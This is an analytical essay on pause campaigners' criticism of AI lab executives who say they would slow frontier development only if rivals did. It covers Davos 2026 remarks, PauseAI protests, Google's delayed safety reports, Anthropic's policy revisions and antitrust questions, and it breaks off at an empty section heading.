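# Pause advocates' criticism of AI labs that say they would pause if others did

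## What have lab leaders said about pausing, and who objects?

Several heads of the companies that build the most capable AI models have said they would welcome a slowdown, or even a halt, if every other developer joined in, but that none of them can stop alone. Pause campaigners, including PauseAI and PauseAI US, reply that executives who mean this should commit to it publicly and lobby governments for a binding pause. Both sides say a lasting pause would have to be international, but they disagree about who is responsible for bringing one about.

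Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. In this argument, a pause means that labs stop training more capable frontier models but existing ones stay in use. Two labs, A and B, that are each about to train their next model could stop or slow down in three ways. In a unilateral pause, A stops whatever B does. In a conditional commitment, A keeps training but publicly promises to stop once B credibly does the same. The promise requires little of A until B acts, but B, the press and A's own staff can hold A to it. In a coordinated slowdown, an agreement, law or treaty binds both labs to stop or slow down.

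Executives have mostly stated preferences about how fast the world should develop AI, or predicted what they and their rivals would do in other circumstances. Both are weaker than a conditional commitment, which is a promise that they could break.

### Hassabis and the 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it. Lab leaders Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic refused to sign.

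*The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of Hassabis, quotes him as saying that a six-month moratorium "doesn't help" because only the signatories would stop, and "you need the whole world to pause, including China". He also asked, "Who would have monitored it?" He thought a pause might do harm, since chips and data centres would keep improving while it lasted.

Most of this is an objection to a pause that leaves some actors out and has no inspectors. Only the worry about hardware also applies to a worldwide pause, and it is hard to reconcile with what he said at Davos in 2026. Hassabis did see one reason for hope in the existing race, which was that "there are only a few leading actors, and we all know each other". His refusal indicates what he thought a useful pause would need, but he did not say that DeepMind would stop if the rest of the world did.

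Two months later, Hassabis and the heads of the other major labs signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He told Mallaby that he would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits, but he signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the claim that there was no risk at all. So he shared much of the letter-writers' worry, though he rejected the pause they called for.

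*Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026) reproduces a 2025 conversation in Paris in which Hassabis said he hoped for a "CERN for AGI", an international collaboration to take the last few steps towards artificial general intelligence (AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human being). CERN is the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run jointly. Hassabis also wanted a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, to monitor risky projects. He said something like the UN would be ideal, but geopolitics made that look unlikely.

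Amodei, on the same stage, agreed that these decisions were too big for any one person. He said that if he built too slowly, "authoritarian countries could win", but if he built too fast, the safety risks could prevail. Both men favored institutions that did not exist, but neither said what his company would give up to get them.

### Davos, January 2026

The two met on stage again at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, still put AGI five to ten years away. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years, perhaps a little longer. According to the forum's transcript, Hassabis said it might be good to have a "slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting" so that society can get this right, and added, "But that would require some coordination." Amodei replied, "I prefer your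 timelines."

Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, who was moderating, raised the point with Amodei. He said he wished the world had five to ten years, and asked aloud why the labs could not slow down to Hassabis's timeline. "Well, you could just slow down," she said. He answered that they could not, because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", and it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. He proposed that the United States stop selling advanced chips to China. The remaining competition would then be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

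Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #153*, quotes a firmer version of that last remark from the commentator Andrew Curran, who reported that Amodei would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to slow down if theirs were the only two groups in the race. In the transcript, Amodei said he would prefer more time and predicted that he and Hassabis would reach an agreement, but he did not commit to one. He also left out OpenAI and xAI, which would still be racing if China fell behind.

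No lab can meet Amodei's condition, since Washington decides where American chips go. He does lobby for it, though, and told Beddoes that his recommendation had not changed. He asks governments for chip controls rather than a pause.

The controls also serve a second purpose for Amodei. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, a newsletter essay published that week, describes his 2024 proposal that a coalition of democracies should keep key technologies from authoritarian states, use AI to achieve military superiority and turn it into "a durable advantage". A slowdown on those terms would come after the democracies had secured their lead, so it would be quite different from an agreement in which China and the United States stop together.

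Near the end of the session, Beddoes suggested that perhaps everyone should hope AGI takes longer. "I would prefer that," Hassabis said. "I think that would be better for the world." Beddoes ended the exchange by replying, "Well, you guys could do something about that." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* attributed Hassabis's words to Amodei, but both the Forum's transcript and Gee's list Hassabis as the speaker.

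Hassabis went further in a separate Davos interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. She asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined it, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he said, and returned to his idea of a CERN for AI. But he added, in remarks quoted by Nonzero, that if one company, one nation or even the whole West paused, "it's no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He said international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

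Commentators disagreed on whether Hassabis's answer counted as support for a pause. The pseudonymous writer deepfates, whom Mowshowitz quotes, took it to mean that Hassabis would go full speed ahead until somebody else had solved international coordination. Mowshowitz read it as support from someone who would not pause first. Hassabis's wording fits Mowshowitz's reading better, because Chang asked him whether he would advocate a pause and he gave a qualified yes.

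The activist Michaël Trazzi had earlier gone on hunger strike to demand that Hassabis publicly state that DeepMind *will* halt frontier development if all the other major labs agree to. Mowshowitz remarked that Hassabis turned out to agree with Trazzi. Hassabis did agree with the sentiment, but he spoke of what he himself would recommend, which is less than a promise to pause, and he named no test for whether the other labs had joined. He may not have been free to say more. As Mowshowitz points out, Hassabis would need the backing of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and would presumably lose his job if he tried to pause without it.

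Nonzero called the answer "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other players to agree soon. The same criticism could apply to Elon Musk, who runs xAI and had said on camera in December that he would love to slow down both AI and robotics.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, two months after the open letter. According to Longterm Wiki, Maxime Fournes now runs it as chief executive and Meindertsma chairs the board. PauseAI is a network of volunteers with national chapters, which protest, lobby and try to inform the public. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter costs around £100,000 a year and had funding from the international body, PauseAI Global, until mid-2026.

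PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 in total over three years, across more than 15 countries. By comparison, OpenAI spent $3 million on lobbying in 2025 alone and Google spent $13.1 million, according to Transformer.

PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded and leads as executive director, is a separate organisation from PauseAI. It has its own website, so the proposal on PauseAI's site, which critics usually quote, is not Elmore's text.

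That proposal has gone through several versions. PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to the training of anything stronger than GPT-4, to last until developers can make such systems safe and the public can control them democratically. PauseAI (2025) changed the target to "the most powerful general AI systems" and described the pause as temporary. The main instrument in both is a treaty under which developers may train general models only if their safety can be guaranteed. A model falls under the rule if it meets any one of these tests:

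- It has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- Its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
- Its expected abilities exceed a set level. In 2024 that level was GPT-4's; in 2025 it was a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects.

Frontier models passed the ability test long ago, so the rule would now catch every new one.

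An international agency modelled on the IAEA would approve large training runs and the release of new models. Governments would look for cheating by tracking AI chips, inspecting data centres, monitoring energy use and encouraging whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks this is feasible because so few firms control the supply of AI chips. The 2025 version adds that the treaty needs both the United States and China, and that no single country should be able to veto it. By April 2026, PauseAI (2026) had added a different veto, which would let a large enough coalition of countries block the deployment of even a safe superhuman system.

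PauseAI wants training to stop until there is proof that the systems are safe. It accepts that the proof may never come, in which case it thinks the world should never train them. This is much more than Hassabis or Amodei said they wanted when they shared a stage at Davos, where Hassabis spoke of a slightly slower pace. An executive who lobbied hard for what he said there could still disappoint the campaigners.

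The line "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now" in PauseAI's proposal has caused confusion. PauseAI wants the United States, or California alone, to go first because nearly all the leading companies are there. A reader can fairly take this as a call for a unilateral pause, which the executives call useless. Yet in the next paragraph PauseAI writes that nobody can expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage by pausing "for a long time" while others continue, and concludes that the pause must be global. *Theory of Change*, also by PauseAI, says more bluntly that PauseAI does not expect any single company or country to pause. The most likely reading, given the words "for a long time," is that a country could pause alone briefly while governments negotiate but could not hold out for years.

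Elmore gave a different explanation when a reader asked whether the line amounted to unilateral pausing. She said it made a moral point, that every actor ought to refrain from advancing dangerous capabilities whether or not the others do, even though ideally everyone would pause and then agree on standards for safe development. The reader had suggested a more careful slogan, a pause "only if everyone stops at once". Elmore preferred the blunt one because she thought the danger was already too great to sort out the technical details before pausing.

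Elmore, speaking for herself and not for PauseAI US, added that a unilateral pause would be safer than none. If American labs stopped, she argued, their competitors would have no frontier research to imitate and would need longer to reach the same insights. This directly answers Hassabis's claim that a halt by one country is no use, but it is open to doubt. Another participant in the discussion had argued that even if the labs had obeyed the 2023 letter, it would have done nothing to stop China from catching up in chips and algorithms. Elmore's argument requires competitors to depend heavily on the leading labs' research, and a unilateral pause would delay them less if they can discover more for themselves.

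Whether or not she is right, PauseAI's proposed treaty would cover every country and send inspectors into data centres. That would address Hassabis's complaint that the 2023 letter lacked worldwide membership and monitoring.

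## What did PauseAI's protests ask of the labs from 2023 to 2025?

PauseAI mostly asked governments for a pause. When protesters addressed a company directly, they usually asked for something less than a pause. They asked Meta to stop publishing its models' weights, OpenAI to give up military clients, and Google to publish the safety information it had promised. The Google case is the most relevant to the argument about pausing because Google had made its promise in writing.

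### Brussels, May 2023

On 23 May 2023, five members of PauseAI stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels to protest against an AI event the company was hosting. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023) reports that one of their placards read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". PauseAI's *About Us* describes this as the group's first public action, but PauseAI's list of protests starts a few days earlier, outside Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco.

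PauseAI (2023) chose Microsoft as its target because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and thought it was well placed to support a pause. But PauseAI's main demand was that governments, especially the European Union, hold a summit on the risks of AI and pause development until society was prepared. PauseAI argued in its press release, as in its later proposal, that no company or country would stop first, so governments had to agree on the pause internationally. Hassabis and Amodei give much the same reason for not stopping alone.

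Microsoft replied that it was "optimistic" about AI and that everyone building or using it shared an obligation to act responsibly, but it did not address the pause. Within weeks, the British government announced a summit of the kind PauseAI had asked for, though the protests were probably too small to have caused the decision.

### Meta and OpenAI

Elmore organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023, though PauseAI lists it as "not officially PauseAI". Meta was publishing its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safety measures, and Meta cannot take the weights back. In the announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, Elmore called on Meta to stop releasing weights, take AI risks seriously and accept responsibility for harms its models caused.

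Meta could have met the first demand without slowing down. OpenAI and Google already kept their weights private and were training frontier models as fast as anyone. IEEE Spectrum's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* noted that opponents of the protest thought open development was the only way to ensure trust in the technology. Meta kept releasing its weights, and by May 2024 its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, was promoting Llama 3 as "our latest state-of-the-art open source model".

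On 12 February 2024, dozens of people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters as employees were leaving work. PauseAI organised the protest with No AGI, a group that opposes building AGI even if it is safe. A month earlier, OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and reports followed that it was taking on the Pentagon as a client. The protesters demanded that OpenAI "end its relationship with the Pentagon and not take any military clients". They also pleaded with its engineers to stop working on advanced AI.

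In VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*, Elmore said her group's larger aim was "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". She presented the policy change as one of several times OpenAI had dropped a promise. She said Altman had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, but that in November it turned out the board could not. She asked "what is the point of these policies" if they do not restrict the company.

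OpenAI's work with the Pentagon was a poor example for Elmore to use. OpenAI had announced that it was working on open-source cybersecurity tools and was in talks about preventing suicide among veterans, but the call to protest mentioned neither. Some people came because they thought OpenAI was helping with weapons. The usage policy also covered only OpenAI's public services, so the old wording would not have prevented a separate military contract. Elmore later said she had not expected readers to assume the work involved weapons and regretted the miscommunication. VentureBeat reported no response from OpenAI.

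### The Seoul and Paris summits

PauseAI's international protests were aimed mainly at ministers. The first, on 21 October 2023, took place at seven locations in six countries, and a smaller protest followed on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where Britain was holding its summit. On 13 May 2024, a week before the next summit in Seoul, PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries. In London, about 20 people stood outside the government's technology department. Gordon (2024) reported in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* that the protesters wanted governments to freeze development of new frontier models and let it continue only if companies agreed to thorough safety evaluations.

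A draft announcement by PauseAI (2024) for the same day asked policymakers to stop companies from building a superintelligence, with rules that apply before training starts, and asked the summit's guests to put safety ahead of economic growth. It also asked companies to "be vocal about supporting a pause in principle" and to show that they would prefer not to build the technology if that were a viable option.

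That is much less than a conditional commitment. Hassabis arguably met the request when he said "I think so" at Davos in 2026. An executive could fairly complain that campaigners asked for support in principle, then dismissed it as too easy to give once they got some. But Hassabis was answering an interviewer's question, and "vocal" suggests something more. According to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people marched through London a month after Davos to ask chief executives to back a pause publicly.

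PauseAI announced protests in 18 cities between 7 and 11 February 2025 for the Paris summit, with the details for two still unsettled. All the demands in PauseAI's *Next International Protest* were for the summit's organisers and government delegates. PauseAI wanted them to make safety the focus of the summit, work on treaties to rein in the companies and plan international bodies to enforce those treaties.

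US Vice President JD Vance said at the summit that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

PauseAI's next big protest was about a promise AI companies made at the Seoul summit. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai among them. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, set limits on the risk they would accept and be open about how they did both. The commitments were voluntary, and no country enforced them.

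Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, ten months later. The company's disclosures about safety testing came in stages:

- **25 March 2025:** Google made the model available to the public without a safety report.
- **2 April:** A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". Google had already offered the model to all its free users.
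- **16 April:** Google published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing. It had only a brief section on safety and no mention of outside testers.
- **28 April:** Google added a 17-page document with detailed results. It now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

Fortune had also asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, or its American counterpart had examined the model. According to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google did not answer, although it had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini. Google published more technical reports by the end of June but still did not name the testers.

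On 30 June PauseAI staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's London offices. It expected more than 100 people and called the protest its biggest yet. The first demonstration in the area, in 2023, had drawn two people, according to Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*. In PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, the organisers kept the moratorium as their "ultimate goal" but asked only that Google honour promises it had already made.

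PauseAI UK followed this on 29 August with an open letter to Hassabis. Sixty parliamentarians had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, after PauseAI volunteers emailed their MPs. They came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as both houses at Westminster, and the list later grew to 63. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) repeated the three requests from the June protest:

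1. Treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever label it carries.
2. Publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
3. State, for each release, which government agencies and independent testers took part and exactly when.

Google could have agreed to all three and kept training at full speed.

The letter got Google to answer the question it had avoided in April. Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI and with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March, so the British government's testers could not find problems before the public began using it.

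Google denied breaking any promise. "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments," a spokesperson said, adding that its models undergo rigorous checks by AISI and others "as part of our development process". AISI's work on Gemini 2.5 Pro came after hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, so it was part of the development process only if development was still under way then.

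### Did Google break the commitments?

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of explicitly violating paragraph VIII of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and violating the spirit of paragraph I. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), mostly supports that distinction.

Under paragraph VIII, companies must explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models. This is easy to satisfy, since even a company that used no outside testers could comply by saying so. Paragraph VII lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information about how they carry out the first six paragraphs, but paragraph VIII has no such exception. Google declined to answer a direct question in April and named its testers only in August, to a journalist. Google's best defence is that paragraph VIII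 sets no deadline and does not clearly require a separate explanation for every model. On that reading, Google complied at least in part, though very late. PauseAI's word "explicitly" is therefore a little too strong, but five months of silence is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain.

The charge under paragraph I is weaker. Companies must assess risks before deploying a model, and Google says it did. They "should" also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to them. The paragraph also didn't require Google to give AISI early access. It mentions "home governments", meaning the government where a company is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. Nothing in paragraph I requires companies to publish anything. A separate passage commits them to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but again without a date.

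Google and PauseAI therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment and how soon a company has to report. The letter's first two requests would have settled both questions for future models. In December 2025 DeepMind expanded its research partnership with AISI, but a reporting timetable was not among the three topics that Fortune (2025) listed, which were monitoring models' reasoning, the social and emotional effects of AI, and employment.

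### What the case means for a promise to pause

Under paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, a company also commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the model's risks below its thresholds. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had therefore already agreed in writing to a kind of unilateral pause, which depends on how dangerous a model is rather than on what rivals do. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Outsiders can check that judgement only if they know what testing took place and who did it, and Google was slow to provide that information.

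PauseAI argued that if companies can ignore such promises while the risks are low, there is little hope of holding them to account once the stakes are higher. Google could have named the testers in one sentence, whereas a pause could lose it its position in the race. If Google was lax about a signed promise that was so easy to keep, Hassabis's spoken support for a pause, with no terms attached, deserves less weight.

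One late report is limited evidence. Google says it tested the model before release, and a company that neglects a disclosure rule might still keep a promise that every rival and government was watching. But journalists noticed the missing report within days, and a training run continued in secret during a pause would be much harder to detect. Hassabis's question about the 2023 letter, who would monitor it, therefore applies to the labs' promises too.

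Other labs also released products without safety reports. OpenAI published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's model card, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, which came out in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London.

Still, the written text was useful to the campaigners. They could quote a numbered paragraph to Google and ask whether it had complied, and the company eventually disclosed who had tested the model. Nobody could check compliance with "I think so" in the same way, which is a good reason to want a conditional commitment in writing, even from a company that might not keep it. PauseAI's protests up to then had not asked for such a commitment, but Trazzi's hunger strike outside DeepMind did the following month.

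Miller, by contrast, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation" in their place. Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI as it sought to align itself with the Trump administration.

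## Why do advocates say that executives who want a slowdown should lobby for one?

Pause advocates mostly accept that competition can stop a lab from pausing alone. They deny that it can stop a lab from asking for a law. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Executives say that a slowdown would be better for the world.
2. They say that competition stops them from slowing down alone.
3. A law that bound every rival equally would remove that obstacle, and a lab can ask for one without slowing down first.
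4. So a lab that does not ask either does not want the slowdown or ranks it below something else.

Hassabis and Amodei supplied the first two steps of the argument at Davos. The conclusion does not quite follow from them, because an executive could want a slowdown but keep quiet, expecting lobbying to fail or backfire. The argument also needs the premise that lobbying has some chance of working and that its downsides are small compared with what is at stake. Most of the objections dispute that premise.

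### An illustration with two labs

Suppose labs A and B each choose whether to pause or race, and value the outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. The same is true for B, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Transformer used the term for the executives' position at Davos.

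A legal penalty can solve this problem, but promises can't, because each lab gains by breaking its word while the other keeps to the deal. If the law fines a lab 2 for racing, the lab gets 2 instead of 4 when it races alone and −1 instead of 1 when both race, so pausing is better whatever its rival does. Any penalty above 1 has this effect. Both labs then pause, get 3 each, and pay no fine, so both should want the law.

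The law is worth 2 to each lab, the difference between payoffs of 3 and 1. If A could raise the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points, A should be willing to spend up to 0.2 on lobbying. But A would prefer B to do the lobbying, since the law binds both labs whichever one lobbied for it. A lab could therefore want the law and still stay silent, though an executive would be unlikely to give this reason in public.

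Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it builds. Each lab then prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. This is an assurance game, and credible mutual promises can be enough to get both labs to pause. With these numbers, A should pause once it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause.

The executives' statements are consistent with both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, since in both the labs prefer pausing together to racing together. Advocates therefore have good reason to ask for a public commitment as well as lobbying, because a commitment could be enough to bring about a pause in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma would require a law.

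Neither helps if a lab expects to win and values winning above a joint pause. Elmore doubts that competition is the main problem. In *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, she said that even a company with no competitors would have "plenty of incentive to race ahead". If she is right, the executives' second step is wrong, and a law is needed even for a lab with no rivals.

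### Elmore's case against Anthropic

Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*, applies the argument to Anthropic, the lab with the best reputation for safety. The title, Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed", adapts a Roman senator's slogan about Carthage. The essay seems to date from the first half of 2026, because it mentions Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over military use of its model Claude and is not among the posts Elmore published from 21 June on.

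Elmore's broadest charge is that a lab that calls itself responsible protects the others. She argues that people who think the industry has some good members hesitate to oppose it as a whole, which makes regulation harder to win. She also accuses Amodei of using "selective counterfactuals". In her account, Anthropic compares a world in which it builds frontier AI with one in which worse people do, and leaves out what it could do to stop anyone from building superintelligence. She had made a related complaint in early 2024, when she told Trazzi in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that the labs "captured the people who cared" about safety by hiring them.

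The mechanism is plausible, but Elmore offers no evidence of how large the effect is, and it can also work the other way. When a frontier lab says it can accept a regulation, its rivals find it harder to call the regulation unworkable. Something like this happened in California in 2024.

### Anthropic's lobbying record

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, and let the state sue them. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent the legislature a letter headed "Support if amended". It asked for the bill to hold companies responsible for catastrophes that actually happened, and to drop most enforcement that came before any harm. Legislators accepted many of its changes. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". The second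 letter's subject line named the bill but gave no position.

Elmore is therefore right that Anthropic "didn't actually offer formal support". But Anthropic was more favourable to the bill than Google, Meta or OpenAI. Nidumolu of Reuters reported that Google and Meta had written to the bill's author with concerns, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. Elon Musk of xAI was at least as favourable as Anthropic, saying publicly that California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

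Anthropic's later record is better than Elmore suggests. She writes that Amodei "kind of opposed" a federal ban on state AI laws when he could get credit for it in a live interview, without clearly backing this up. But in June 2025 he published an article in the *New York Times* against a proposed ten-year ban while Congress was considering it. In September 2025 Anthropic formally endorsed SB 53, a narrower California bill that Newsom later signed into law.

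However, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised New York's RAISE bill in 2025 as a risk to smaller companies, though the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power. In his article, Amodei also asked that state laws stick to transparency and avoid being too prescriptive. Elmore claims that most of Anthropic's private lobbying matches that of the other labs, but she names no meeting, lobbyist or document, so her claim is hard to assess.

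Big tech and AI companies spent $109 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer, including $26.3 million by Meta, $17.8 million by Amazon and $4.9 million by the chipmaker Nvidia. These totals show that the industry can afford to lobby, but not what each company asked for. Anthropic also gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation.

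The advocates' best point is that a lab could have fully supported all of these bills without asking for a slowdown. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Even SB 1047, which had stronger enforcement, would not have limited the pace of training. The only measure Amodei pressed for that would slow anyone down was chip controls, which would slow China.

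### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Elmore also writes that Anthropic dropped its voluntary safety commitments "TWICE because they wanted to violate them". She means the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, which set out the safeguards Anthropic's models would need as they became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic also promised in that version to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but later versions do not include this promise.

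Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and longer studies ended only after stronger models were out. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act.
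- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that if a careful lab paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The executives made this argument at Davos, and Anthropic has now written it into company policy. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

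The advocates have a case, since Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause that did not depend on its rivals. But Elmore's account of Anthropic's motive goes further than the evidence. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, having to stop while less careful labs went on, "has not yet arisen". By that account, it changed the promise before it had to either pause or break it. That is more honest than breaking it quietly, but it also means the promise never led to a pause.

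Elmore does not say which other revision she has in mind, but the most likely one is from May 2025. That month, Anthropic removed some insiders from the list of people that one level of its security safeguards had to protect against, and activated that level for the first time. It said that these threats did not warrant protection.

The new policy does contain two promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation executives cite when explaining why they cannot stop. The promises also aren't conditional commitments in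 the advocates' sense, because they don't take effect when rivals agree to stop. Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions for each promise are met.

Anthropic also addresses lobbying in its policy. It states that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, and it promises "policy advocacy" to that end. Its plans include proposals for a "regulatory ladder", meaning rules that become stricter as risks grow, and these rules could include a pause. In February 2026, however, the proposals were only planned.

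### Is it illegal to ask for a pause?

Elmore says she was told that Anthropic could not agree to a conditional pause because it was "anti-competitive". She does not say who told her. The objection has some legal basis, but it applies to agreements between labs, not to lobbying.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat a coordinated pause the same way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

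Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. A lab that lost an antitrust case could owe three times the damage it had caused. Felstead sees little risk if each lab decides for itself to pause. The risk grows with commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, which would make a pause hold. Matching conditional promises fall somewhere in between, and a cautious company lawyer could reasonably worry about them.

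Antitrust law treats lobbying differently. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). Railroads had run a joint publicity campaign against truckers, their competitors, and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The court held that the Sherman Act does not stop companies from jointly seeking a law, even one "that would produce a restraint or a monopoly", and even if they want to hurt their competitors.

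Ohlhausen, Cooper and colleagues (2006) write in *Enforcement Perspectives on the Noerr-Pennington Doctrine*, a Federal Trade Commission staff report, that the doctrine does not protect boycotts, even those that are part of a genuine effort to influence the government, or sham lobbying that is really an attack on a competitor. *What Encompasses Petitioning?*, a legal chapter on the same doctrine, adds that it does not excuse anticompetitive conduct that takes place before the government approves it.

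Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore sign a joint letter asking Congress to impose a pause, but it would be legally risky for them to agree among themselves to stop training before Congress acted. Felstead notes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear once Congress passed the law, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. So the legal worry that Elmore reports is a reason to lobby for a law, since that is the safest way for the labs to pause.

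### Would the labs write the rules for themselves?

Some people distrust calls for regulation from AI companies because they expect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. A pause could suit the leading labs well, because they would go on selling their existing models while no challenger could train a better one.

Elmore told the Future of Life Institute that the public suspects regulatory capture partly because it cannot believe that executives would build something they think might kill everyone. She thinks executives do believe it but tolerate more risk than the public does. This explains the suspicion, but capture could still happen. Her better answer is that developers should have to prove their systems safe to the people they endanger, and that nobody owes the companies a restart date. If an outside body decides when training can resume, the labs have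 less room to shape the rules in their favor. They would still keep their lead over smaller firms, and legislators might want to limit how much they could profit from that lead.

### The political cost

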